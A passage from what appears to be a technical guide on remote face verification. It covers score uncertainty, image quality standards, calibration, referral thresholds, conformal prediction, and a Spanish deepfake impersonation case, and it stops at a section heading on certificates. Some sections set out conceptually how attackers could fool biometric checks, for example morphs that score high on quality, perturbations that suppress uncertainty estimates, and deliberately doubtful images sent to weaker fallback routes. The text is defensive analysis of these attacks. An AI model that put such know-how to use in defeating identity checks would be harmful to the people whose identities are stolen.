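A comparison can be doubtful for three reasons. The sample may be poor, for instance because the room was dark or the phone moved. The score may be so close to the threshold that a second photo of the same person could get the opposite decision. Or the input may be unlike anything in the network's training data, in which case even a very high score may mean little. These problems can occur separately, so a sharp photo can still score near the threshold.

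*Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition* (Huber, Terhörst and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes the *uncertainty* of a score, which is how much it might vary, from *confidence* in a decision, which is how strongly one should believe that it is correct. A score of 0.9 may be quite uncertain and still justify a confident acceptance if the threshold is 0.35.

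### Sample quality

In biometrics, a good image is one that helps a matcher recognise the person, so even a well-lit portrait is of little use if the subject is wearing a surgical mask. *FaceOracle* (2025) summarises the two kinds of measure in the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5. A *unified quality score* rates the whole image, while *quality components* rate single aspects of the capture (such as lighting and exposure) or the subject (such as pose and expression).

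Germany's Federal Office for Information Security introduced the standard's open reference software, Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ). *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024) traces the idea to a fingerprint quality program that NIST published in 2004. OFIQ has ten capture-related measures and converts its results to a 0–100 scale. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) adapts the capture-related measures to photos of identity cards, which remote services also have to read.

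Component measures are useful because they show the user what to fix, but their values can differ between demographic groups. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) found that OFIQ's measures of average brightness and dynamic range gave lower values for darker skin, although its unified score showed no noticeable difference between skin tones. A service that required a minimum brightness would ask dark-skinned customers to retake their photos more often.

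Neural networks can produce a unified score in several ways. MagFace is a matcher trained to give better images longer embeddings, before any rescaling. SER-FIQ runs one image through a network many times with different parts switched off, and gives a low score if the embedding changes a lot. *FaceQAN* (2022) adds adversarial noise to the image and measures how the embedding changes. All three rate one image at a time rather than the pair being compared.

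### How much a score might vary

Suppose a selfie scores 0.42 against a licence photo and the threshold is 0.35. Assume that new selfies of the same person would give normally distributed scores with an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that a repeat falls below the threshold is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.35-0.42}{0.05}\right)=\Phi(-1.4)\approx 8\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold would be seven standard deviations away and the chance would be negligible. The 8% depends on 0.42 being the true average. If it is just one noisy reading, a repeat will differ from it with a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt2$, or about 0.07, and the chance is about 16%.

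Neither figure is the chance that the person is an impostor. A woman using her sister's licence might score close to 0.42 every time.

The simplest measure of confidence is the distance between the score and the threshold, which is 0.07 in both cases. For acceptances, this distance is no more useful than a stricter threshold, because distrusting every accepted score below 0.40 has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.40. An estimate of the standard deviation adds information because it can differ between two pairs with the same score.

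Huber and colleagues obtain one by *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. They pass each image through the network 100 times and record the standard deviation of every number in its embedding. For embeddings $x$ and $y$ of length 1, with standard deviations $\Delta_{x_i}$ and $\Delta_{y_i}$, the uncertainty of the cosine score is approximately

$$\Delta_S=\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2\,\Delta_{x_i}^2+\sum_i x_i^2\,\Delta_{y_i}^2}$$

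If every standard deviation is 0.035, this gives $0.035\sqrt2$, or about 0.05. The formula ignores correlations between the numbers in an embedding. Dropout also measures how much the score depends on particular parts of the network, which may differ from how much the score would change with a new photo. Before relying on the 8%, a bank should compare the predicted variation with the variation in scores across repeated selfies from real customers. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026), which uses dropout when searching for faces in a database, notes that the resulting scores carry no statistical guarantee by themselves.

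A *probabilistic embedding*, which Shi and Jain introduced for faces in 2019, avoids the repeated passes. The network gives each number in the embedding a mean and a variance, so a blurred image should get larger variances. The *mutual likelihood score* then measures how well two such embeddings fit a single person. For each of the $L$ numbers, let $d_l$ be the difference between the two means and $v_l$ the sum of the two variances. The score is

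$$-\frac12\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{d_l^2}{v_l}+\ln v_l\right)-\frac L2\ln 2\pi$$

Leaving out the constant, one number in the embedding contributes:

| Difference between the means | Combined variance 0.01 | Combined variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| 0.3 | −2.20 | 0.48 |

With the larger variance, a small difference is weaker evidence for a match and a large difference is weaker evidence against one.

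The newest work of this kind is on voices. *U3-xi* (2026) and *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) put the uncertainty into the cosine score itself. With $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_p$ for the uncertainties of reference and probe, $I$ for the identity matrix and $\rho$ for a weight, which *U3-xi* learns from data, the score is

$$s_u=\frac{r\cdot p}{\sqrt{r^{\top}(I+\rho\Sigma_r)^{-1}r}\;\sqrt{p^{\top}(I+\rho\Sigma_p)^{-1}p}}$$

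Uncertainty makes the denominator smaller, so it can only increase a positive score. If $\rho\Sigma_p$ is 0.21 times the identity matrix and the reference has no uncertainty, the score rises by a factor of $\sqrt{1.21}=1.1$. A score of 0.33 becomes 0.363 and passes a threshold of 0.35. This may help genuine speakers on bad telephone lines, but it would raise the score of an impostor on a noisy line by the same factor. Anyone who adopts the method has to choose a new threshold and repeat the attack tests.

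### Error-versus-reject curves

To test a measure of doubt, researchers sort the comparisons by it, discard the most doubtful 1%, then 2% and so on, and recalculate the error rate each time. Plotting the results gives an *error-versus-reject curve*. Suppose a matcher wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 genuine pairs. If the 100 most doubtful pairs include 30 of those errors, discarding them leaves 20 errors in 900 pairs, which reduces the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 5% to 2.2%. Discarding 100 pairs at random would leave it at about 5%.

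Huber and colleagues used the curves to compare the score's distance from the threshold with a confidence measure that also includes the score's uncertainty. They tested three matchers at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. Including the uncertainty helped only slightly on Adience, a set of 26,000 photos of varying quality, and more on XQLFW, which includes artificially degraded photos. In some cases, discarding pairs by the quality of the worse image worked better than discarding them by score uncertainty.

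Another approach is to train a separate network to predict which images will make a comparison unreliable. Xie, Byrne and Zisserman (2020), in *Inducing Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Face Recognition*, trained one on about 500 million pairs of photos, each pair showing the same person. They assumed that the worse image causes any shortfall in the pair's score. At an FMR of one in a million, one matcher accepted 20.2% of genuine pairs on IJB-C, a difficult set of celebrity photos and video frames. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the lowest predicted confidence raised that share to 51.0%.

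That is a large gain for a 10% loss, and the choice of FMR probably explains much of it. The test had 39 million pairs of different people, so about 39 false matches determined the threshold. If a few dozen pairs of blurred images of different people had unusually high scores, removing them would allow a much lower threshold for the remaining comparisons.

Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found that unrecognisable images of two different people can match each other. When they made faces unrecognisable by blurring, covering or shrinking them, the embeddings gathered in one cluster, far from those of recognisable images of the same people. The network had been trained mostly on recognisable faces, so distance from the cluster's centre measures one way in which an input can be unlike the training data.

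In their test, a pair was "unsure" if either face lay too close to the cluster, and they counted every unsure pair as a refusal. The FNMR on IJB-C still fell from 45.4% to 18.9% at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Extra refusals can't reduce the FNMR, so the whole improvement must have come from a lower threshold. This helps honest users but weakens security, because the lower threshold also applies to sharp selfies. An impostor who resembles the victim and takes a clear picture therefore has a better chance of being accepted than before.

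Kail, Fedyanin and colleagues (2022), in *ScaleFace*, compared several measures on IJB-C with the same matcher. They discarded up to half of the pairs and calculated the area under the curve of genuine pairs accepted, scaled so that 1 is the best possible result. At an FMR of 0.01%, the areas were:

| Measure of doubt | Area |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.808 |
| Length of the embedding before rescaling | 0.906 |
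| MagFace | 0.907 |
| Probabilistic embedding | 0.920 |
| ScaleFace, a learned confidence for each image | 0.934 |

The length of the embedding, which costs nothing to calculate, achieved nearly four fifths of ScaleFace's improvement over random choice.

All of these face results are at least four years old, and they may be too favourable. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports that having the same people in training and test data can inflate accuracy at a low FMR by an order of magnitude. Several of the matchers were trained on celebrity photos, and IJB-C also consists of celebrities, so some people may appear in both.

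### Turning scores into probabilities

A service might prefer to know that a decision has a 97% chance of being right. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, start with a confidence of 50% at the threshold $\tau$ and let it rise evenly to 100% at the ends of the scale. For an accepted score $s$ it is

$$c=\frac12+\frac{s-\tau}{2(1-\tau)}$$

A score of 0.42 with a threshold of 0.35 therefore gets a confidence of 55%. This number can be read as a probability only after *calibration*, which adjusts the angles between embeddings until the confidence matches the share of correct decisions in a set of labelled pairs. The adjustment doesn't change any decisions.

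The usual test is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ decisions into $M$ bins by confidence, and in each bin $B_m$ compares the share of correct decisions with the average confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of decisions at each confidence level. For example, if 800 decisions have a confidence of 95% but 90% are correct, and another 200 have a confidence of 60% but 70% are correct, the ECE is $0.8\times5+0.2\times10=6$ percentage points. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, calibration reduced the ECE of four matchers on IJB-C from 22–31% to 0.5–2.2%.

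These low ECE values provide almost no evidence about false acceptances. The test had 19,557 pairs of the same person and 15,638,932 pairs of different people, so a program that rejected every pair with 99.875% confidence would also have an ECE of practically zero.

The best of the four matchers would accept about 18,400 genuine pairs and 1,560 false ones, so nearly 8% of its acceptances would be wrong. Giving each acceptance a confidence of 99.9% would therefore be a serious exaggeration, but it would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the expected calibration error (ECE), because acceptances make up only 0.13% of the pairs. A bank should ask for the calibration error of acceptances alone, measured with a realistic mix of customers and impostors.

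Making a confidence measure better at identifying wrong decisions can also make it less well calibrated. Xu and colleagues note that two blurred faces may get a high score and thus a high confidence. When they included image uncertainty, the measure identified wrong decisions better, but at their recommended setting its expected calibration error (ECE) on IJB-C rose from 0.45% to 1.36%.

Commercial "confidence scores" need the same checks. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) tested five cloud services, including Amazon's, and found that each had a different distribution of scores. According to *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a study of impersonation at high-security thresholds, the formula behind such scores isn't public. A score of 0.99 from one of these services therefore doesn't show that there is a 99% chance the faces match.

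A *likelihood ratio* does not depend on the mix of people in the test. It is the probability of a score if the two samples come from one person, divided by the probability of that score if they come from different people. Multiplying it by the odds before the comparison gives the odds afterwards. If 1% of applicants are zero-effort impostors, the odds that an applicant is genuine start at 99 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 99,000 to 1.

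This works only if "different people" is the right alternative. Suppose the dishonest 1% inject videos of their victims, and these videos get the same scores as the victims would. The ratio for genuine user against attacker is then 1 at every score, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. This problem can't be detected with a calibration set that contains no attacks.

### Doubt measures under attack

The studies of score uncertainty, learned confidence and calibration used ordinary photos or photos that the researchers had degraded, for instance by blurring or compressing them. A fraudster, however, wants a clear picture with a high score. An injected video of the victim can be sharp, score far above the threshold and resemble the training portraits, so all three reasons for doubt may be absent.

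The most direct evidence comes from *Face Morphing Attacks and Face Image Quality* (Fu and Damer, 2022), which tested whether ten quality measures could separate morphs from genuine photos, using six morphing techniques and five datasets. MagFace did best, with an average equal error rate of 25.8%. SER-FIQ, the measure based on repeated passes through the network, had 42.9%, and FaceQnet, a learned quality score, had 49.6%, which is close to chance.

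MagFace's modest success depended on morphs getting lower quality scores than genuine photos. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *StableMorph*, made morphs with a newer image generator and rated them with OFIQ, whose unified score in their test was based on MagFace:

| Average score | Genuine photos | New morphs |
|---|---|---|
| Unified quality, FRLL dataset | 56.6 | 85.4 |
| Unified quality, FRGC dataset | 61.9 | 85.4 |
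| Sharpness, FRLL dataset | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| Sharpness, FRGC dataset | 68.2 | 75.5 |

The relationship has reversed, with these morphs now scoring higher in quality than the genuine photos. If the FRLL scores were normally distributed with the reported spread, a minimum quality of 70 would let through about 97% of the morphs and only 26% of the genuine photos. Differences in pose or expression between the two groups might explain part of the gap. The morphs could match both contributors at an FMR of 0.1% about as well as older morphs did, so their higher quality didn't make them less useful to an attacker.

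Attackers can also target the measure itself. In an example from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024), which used a general image-quality model rather than one for faces, a small perturbation raised a picture's quality score from 3.44 to 9.72, and another lowered a score from 8.52 to 0.25. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which a single noise pattern raises the score of almost any picture, and looks for model designs that resist such attacks. For faces, *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) presents an attack designed to fool a presentation attack detector while keeping the face quality score high.

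Uncertainty estimates have the same weakness because a network calculates them from the input. If $U(x)$ is the estimated uncertainty of input $x$, an attacker can look for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}U(x+\delta)$$

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an *overconfidence attack*, which makes a model more confident than it should be. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) showed that an attacker can ruin an image classifier's confidence estimates without changing any of its answers, so a tester who monitored only accuracy would not notice. The attack needs only very small perturbations because it doesn't have to push the input across a decision boundary.

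Both studies concern general vision systems, and there is little evidence even for those. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found that, apart from one earlier study by the same team, all previous attacks on uncertainty estimates had targeted estimates of noise in the data. Estimates of the network's own uncertainty, which dropout is supposed to provide, had hardly been tested.

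A laboratory could run the missing experiment for face checks with little extra work, using recordings of attacks that a system has already accepted. It would set the doubt measure to flag 1% of genuine users and report what share of the accepted attacks it also flags. If that share were close to 1%, the measure would be no better than chance at finding these attacks. The laboratory should then repeat the test with attacks designed to keep the measured doubt low.

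Testing should also cover the reverse, an *underconfidence attack*, which makes the system treat an input as doubtful. A fraudster would normally avoid looking doubtful, but he may prefer it if doubtful applicants go to a tired reviewer or get a code by text message, and either check is easier to get past than the software.

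## When the system should refuse to decide

Measuring doubt helps only if the service can do something other than accept or refuse a doubtful case. Machine learning researchers call this third outcome a *reject option*. In biometrics, "reject" usually means turning a person away, so *refer* is a clearer word. When the software refers someone, it makes no decision and sends them to another check.

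### Three costs and two thresholds

Suppose that accepting an impostor costs a bank $1,000 on average, refusing a genuine customer costs $20, and a referral costs $5. Let $q$ be the probability that the person is an impostor, given everything the system has measured. The expected costs are

$$\text{accept: }1000\,q\qquad\text{refuse: }20\,(1-q)\qquad\text{refer: }5$$

Accepting is cheaper than referring if $1000\,q<5$, which means $q$ is below 0.5%. Refusing is cheaper than referring if $20\,(1-q)<5$, which means $q$ is above 75%. In between, the bank should refer. With $C_A$, $C_R$ and $C_D$ for the costs of a false accept, a false refusal and a referral, the rule is

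$$\text{accept if }q<\frac{C_D}{C_A},\qquad\text{refuse if }q>1-\frac{C_D}{C_R},\qquad\text{otherwise refer}$$

A bank that could only accept or refuse would refuse everyone with a $q$ above about 2%, where the first two costs are equal. Most people with a $q$ of 3% or 10% are genuine, so referral mainly helps honest customers. It also lets the bank recheck people with a $q$ between 0.5% and 2%, whom it would otherwise accept.

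| False accept | False refusal | Referral | Accept below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20 | $5 | 0.5% | 75% |
| $10,000 | $20 | $5 | 0.05% | 75% |
| $1,000 | $100 | $5 | 0.5% | 95% |
| $1,000 | $20 | $1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| $1,000 | $20 | $15 | 1.5% | 25% |
| $1,000 | $20 | $20 | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, a referral costs as much as wrongly refusing a customer, so it is never worth making. But the cost of a false refusal should include what the customer loses. If a refusal cuts someone off from a welfare payment, $500 may be more realistic than $20. Even a $40 office visit would then be worthwhile for anyone whose $q$ is between 4% and 92%.

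The rule is a variant of one that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that Chow's rule is appropriate only if the probabilities are exact. If the software reports a $q$ of 0.3% for each person in a group where 3% are impostors, the bank accepts them at an expected cost of $30 each instead of paying $5 for a referral. When probabilities are estimated from data, Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to choose thresholds from the measured trade-off between correct and false acceptances.

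*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability lies, so the bank doesn't need an exact $q$ for every applicant. Testing can therefore concentrate on cases near the thresholds. If investigators thoroughly rechecked 600 accepted applications with a $q$ just under 0.5% and found no impostor, the rule of three would put the true share of impostors among such applications below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

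The thresholds for $q$ depend only on the costs, but $q$ itself also depends on how common impostors are. Let $a$ be their share before the check, and let $\Lambda$ be the likelihood ratio for a genuine user against an impostor, now based on all the evidence and not just the match score. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{1}{\Lambda}$$

With the original costs, the thresholds for the evidence are:

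| Impostor share | Accept if $\Lambda$ is above | Refuse if $\Lambda$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 1/30,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1/3,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 1/300 |
| 5% | 10.5 | 1/57 |

A $\Lambda$ of 1 means that the evidence favours neither side. At an impostor share of 0.1%, the rule would accept people even when the check has revealed nothing about them, because accepting them costs $1 on average and referring them costs $5. The arithmetic is right, but following the rule would be a mistake because criminals would soon learn that a useless photo gets them in, and their share would rise. Grother gives 0.01% and 0.1% as possible shares, but says only that the true figure isn't zero and varies with incentives, opportunity, risk and time. A bank should set its thresholds for the share it would face after criminals had found the easiest way in.

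### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed, works with any matcher and gives an error guarantee without needing correct probabilities. It compares a new case with old cases whose true labels are known, and returns every label that the old cases don't rule out.

For a face check, the calibration set could consist of $n$ scores from pairs of images of the same person and $n$ from pairs of different people. For a new score $s$, the software calculates

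$$p_{\text{same}}=\frac{1+\#\{\text{same-person scores}\le s\}}{n+1},\qquad p_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1+\#\{\text{different-person scores}\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

Each label's $p$ is the share of cases at least as unusual as the new one, counting the new case itself. The software keeps a label if its $p$ is above a chosen error level $\varepsilon$.

In the first section's example, with ten same-person and ten different-person scores and $\varepsilon=10\%$, the software rules out "different people" only for scores above 0.58, the highest different-person score. It rules out "same person" only for scores below 0.42, the lowest same-person score. The system therefore accepts someone who scores 0.70, because only "same person" remains, and rejects someone who scores 0.30, because only "different people" remains. At 0.50 both labels remain, so the system refers the person.

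The guarantee comes from ranking cases by how strange they are. If the new case comes from the same source as the $n$ calibration cases with its label, it is equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ ranks. The chance that it falls among the strangest 10%, where the system excludes its true label, is therefore at most 10%.

In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) turn the method into a three-way rule. If one label remains, the system decides. They treat two remaining labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. This reading of the empty set is unreliable if the software looks only at the match score. At $\varepsilon=20\%$, a score of 0.50 leaves no label, although there is nothing novel about it, and a very strange input that scores 0.90 still gets the label "same person". To detect unfamiliar inputs, the measure of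 strangeness has to include something besides the score, such as the distance from the training data.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the basic guarantee is an average over all cases. This makes it almost useless for catching impostors, because if they make up 1% of applicants, a program that labelled everyone "same person" would satisfy a 99% guarantee. The version above avoids this by calibrating the two labels separately, so a bank could allow an error level of 5% for genuine users and 0.01% for strangers. An error level of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 different-person scores, since $p$ cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$.

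The error level also isn't the error rate among the cases the system decides. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set always is. Let $P_0$ be the share of cases with no label, $P_1$ the share with one, and $\sigma$ the error rate among the latter. Then $\varepsilon=P_0+\sigma P_1$, and

$$\sigma=\frac{\varepsilon-P_0}{P_1}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, no set is empty and the system refers half of all cases, then all the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate is 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for software that learns the true label after every case. With a fixed calibration set, the formula needs a further allowance for sampling error, which earlier papers had left out. A guarantee can also require the system to refer many cases. In one of their examples, which did not involve biometrics, the system never gave a single label to more than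 about 40% of cases and left the rest undecided.

### When the attacker chooses the input

All of this assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. An attacker who chooses his input breaks this assumption. Suppose a bank has calibrated with 9,999 ordinary pairs of strangers, none of which scored above 0.70. An injected video of the victim scores 0.90, so $p_{\text{diff}}$ is 1 in 10,000, and at an error level of 0.01% the software rules out "different people" and accepts. It will accept every such video. These errors are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a low error rate only for strangers like those in the calibration set.

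The bank could add attacks to the calibration set, which would extend the guarantee to similar attacks. For new attack species, the guarantee would be very weak. Even if the next species came at random from the same pool as ten known ones, those ten couldn't support an error level below 1/11, or about 9%.

Researchers have restored the guarantee for attackers who can make only small changes. Massena and colleagues define a *robust* prediction set as one that keeps its guarantee for every input within a fixed distance of an exchangeable one. The software calculates how far the attacker could have moved the score, and rules out a label only if it would do so at every score within that distance. For example, if a smoothed matcher's score can change by at most 1.6 per unit of change in the image, an attacker limited to 0.05 units can move it by at most 0.08. At $\varepsilon=10\%$, the system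 then refers scores from 0.34 to 0.66 instead of 0.42 to 0.58, which includes three of the ten genuine users in the example instead of two.

The methods differ mainly in how they calculate this range. Smoothing and formal verification need as much computation here as they do for robustness certificates, so Massena and colleagues instead build a Lipschitz bound into the network, which adds almost no computing time. They also offer a test that calculates the most that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction can fall under changes of any given size. While developing it, they found a subtle mistake in an earlier proof of such a limit, which a later paper had repeated. A bank that relies on one of these guarantees should therefore have someone check the proof as well as the software.

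*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of noisy copies needed for smoothing to one. Its guarantee holds on average over random noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed, so the server would have to draw new noise for every check. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes another variant that covers most perturbations rather than the worst one. This produces smaller sets but is poorly suited to security, because an attacker will look for the perturbations it leaves out.

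Another option is to calibrate on deliberately perturbed images. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that coverage under attack changed steadily with the strength of the perturbations used for calibration. A tester could therefore pick a strength that keeps coverage close to its target over a range of attacks. Their theory and experiments cover particular attacks, so a better-designed one might still do more damage.

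*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which is about detecting network attacks, tries to avoid the problem by computing the score from a representation that the attacker's permitted changes don't affect. Such a representation is hard to find in remote face verification, because the attacker may control the whole image and the phone that sends it.

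### Combining warnings without hiding one

A face check can produce several warnings, including the matcher's uncertainty, the scores of the presentation and injection detectors, and a measure of how unfamiliar the input is. Suppose each runs from 0 (no concern) to 1, and the service refers anyone whose average is above 0.5. An injected video of the victim might score 0.02, 0.05, 0.98 and 0.05, in that order. The average is 0.275, so the system accepts the video even though the injection detector's score strongly indicates an attack.

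Hendrickx and colleagues describe the simple alternative of referring the person if any check raises an alarm. This causes more false alarms. If each of four checks flags 1% of genuine users, together they may flag up to 4%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer might have to limit each check to 0.25%, and each would then miss more attacks.

Averaging is more useful for detectors that look for the same kind of attack. When NIST added the scores of four presentation attack detectors, the combined score worked better than the best single detector. A sensible design would therefore average the scores of detectors that look for the same kind of attack, but let an alarm for any kind trigger a referral.

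Probability theory leads to much the same design. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of genuine users and $\pi_k$ the share of impostors who use method $k$, and let $\lambda_k$ be the number of times more probable the evidence is under that method than for a genuine user. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\sum_k\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_g}\,\lambda_k$$

The terms are added together, so a low value for masks can't cancel a high one for injection. If 0.05% of checks are injection attacks and the evidence is 200 times as probable under injection as with a genuine user, that term alone is about 0.1. The probability of an impostor is then at least 9%, so under the original costs the system can't accept, however good the face match is.

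This calculation doesn't work for an unfamiliar input, because nobody knows how probable the evidence is under an attack that nobody has seen. The matcher can't be relied on to detect that an input is unfamiliar either. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that models trained to separate classes usually contain no information about how common an input is, so detecting novelty takes a separate model of the training data. An alarm from that model justifies referring the case but not refusing it, since an honest customer with a new phone or an unusual headscarf may also look unfamiliar.

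### Retries and other routes

The reason for a referral should determine what happens next. If the room was too dark, the customer can turn on a light and take another photo. If the injection detector flagged the first attempt, another photo from the same phone proves little, and a good result on the second try shouldn't override the first.

Referral also creates extra chances for attackers. Suppose that each attempt ends in acceptance with probability $A$, in referral with probability $D$ and in refusal otherwise, and that the service answers every referral with another attempt, up to $k$ in total. If the attempts are independent, the probability of eventual acceptance is

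$$A+DA+D^2A+\dots+D^{k-1}A=A\,\frac{1-D^k}{1-D}$$

In an invented example, the service accepts a genuine user 90% of the time and refers them 8% of the time. It accepts an attacker 2% of the time and refers them 90% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Genuine users accepted | Attackers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 8.2% |
| Unlimited | 97.8% | 20.0% |

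The second attempt helps honest people a lot, but from the third on, nearly all the benefit goes to attackers. An attacker who learns from each referral could succeed more often than the table shows, particularly if the software displays what to fix.

After the retries, a service might send a code to the customer's phone, ask them to visit an office, or pass the case to a reviewer. If the software accepts a share $A$ of attackers and refers a share $D$, and the next route accepts a share $B$ of those it receives, the total share accepted is $A+DB$. With $A=0.3\%$, $D=30\%$ and $B=20\%$, the total is 6.3%, of which only 0.3 percentage points come from the software. An attacker who deliberately makes his picture doubtful can push $D$ towards 100%, and his chance of success then approaches 20%. The service would need to strengthen the next route, since better face software would hardly help.

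An office visit removes the attacker's control over the camera and the data path. But it is hard on customers who live far away, work during office hours or can't travel, so it matters who has to make the trip.

### Who ends up being referred

Grother lists very poor images, long-term ageing and children as the main remaining sources of error in face recognition. Children change quickly and adults age steadily, so an old reference photo causes problems for both. Grother also distinguishes attackers from honest people who can't use the system properly, and expects the number of such people to depend on age, practice, training, device design and whether anyone helps. In the DHS test, active systems refused older users more often, which fits this expectation. Deng and colleagues expect physical causes as well, because skin of different colours reflects light differently, and clothing, hairstyles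 and make-up affect how recognisable a face is. They left balancing their "unsure" outcome across groups to other research.

Using the same threshold for everyone can burden some groups much more than others. If a service refers 2% of young adults and 10% of pensioners to an office, a pensioner is five times as likely to have to travel, even if nobody is wrongly refused in the end.

Conformal prediction can be calibrated separately for each group, which gives every group the same error guarantee. However, this may only shift the inequality from errors to referrals. If members of a group often match each other, the system needs a higher acceptance threshold for that group to keep false acceptances equally rare, and it will then refer more of the group's genuine users. The service would also have to know which group each person belongs to. It should at least publish referral rates by group,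 along with how long people took to get through, because a table of final errors would show neither.

### Whether a human reviewer is safer

The cost rule assumed that $5 buys a correct answer. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts a share $m$ of the impostors and refuses 5% of the genuine customers. The expected cost of a referral becomes

$$5+1000\,m\,q+20\times0.05\,(1-q)$$

and the range in which a referral is worthwhile shrinks quickly:

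| Impostors the reviewer misses | Accept below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 74% |
| 5% | 0.63% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.75% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 70% | No referrals | No referrals |

A reviewer who misses 5% of impostors is useful, but the bank shouldn't send them anyone with a $q$ above 20%. If the reviewer misses 70% of impostors, no case is worth a $5 review.

Grother describes people's ability to detect morphs as "poor", citing a 2023 study of human observers by Godage and colleagues. This is a problem for a passport office that relies on a clerk to approve photos. Grother still expects to need human face comparison, and recommends online courses from Norway's border police on comparing faces and recognising morphs. But completing a course doesn't show how often an officer misses morphs. A passport office could measure that by mixing known morphs into officers' ordinary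 work and counting how many they approve. The mixture should contain few morphs, because an officer who sees 500 honest applicants for every fraudulent one may judge differently from a volunteer who knows that half the pictures are fake.

The US Department of Homeland Security has published a checklist for spotting deepfakes that includes blur on the face but not elsewhere, doubled eyebrows or chins, changes of skin tone near the edge of the face, and unnatural blinking. These are flaws in particular software, so the list will be less useful as the software improves. In a demonstration that Grother presents, someone with a swapped-in face blinked and moved their head on video, and the frames matched the victim's photos with high scores.

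In a case in Spain, a company's security staff were watching a video call live when a suspected impostor's face-changing software lagged, and they saw his own face for about a second. Police announced his arrest in Murcia in August 2026. They accuse him of impersonating people in video calls with the company, which issues certificates for electronic signatures. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he held up forged identity cards while the software changed his face in real time to match the photos. He made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people.

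Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) adds that the investigation began after the company reported a series of suspicious requests, and that police haven't said how many attempts succeeded. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the staff were fooled. Europa Press writes that the man managed to impersonate several victims, which suggests that some attempts succeeded but may only mean that he appeared under their names.

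The glitch is weak evidence that human reviewers can detect face swaps, because the staff noticed the swap when it stopped working, which is far easier than noticing one that works. The company's reports of suspicious requests are more encouraging, since a pattern across many calls can look odd even if each call looks genuine. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues that injection attack detection could have protected the company. That is plausible, but the published accounts don't show which defences the company already had or whether this attack would have triggered them.

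Police in this case also linked the suspect to more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered with stolen identities. If the fallback is a text-message code sent to a number the applicant has just supplied, the code may therefore reach the impostor, even if the phone company has the victim's name on file. A number the bank has known for years is better evidence, provided nobody has recently transferred it.

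A reviewer on a video call sees only what the applicant's device sends, so a false video that got past the software may also get past the reviewer. If the injection detector raised the alarm, the bank should send the applicant to a counter or a kiosk with its own camera. A remote reviewer is more useful when an honest customer has a damaged licence, an old photo or a badly lit room, because the reviewer can ask what went wrong.

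## What certificates and rules require, and how long the evidence lasts

A bank that can't run its own attack tests has to rely on a certificate or a vendor's claim to meet an official standard. How strong that evidence is depends on what the laboratory tested and what has changed since the test.

### The FIDO face certificate

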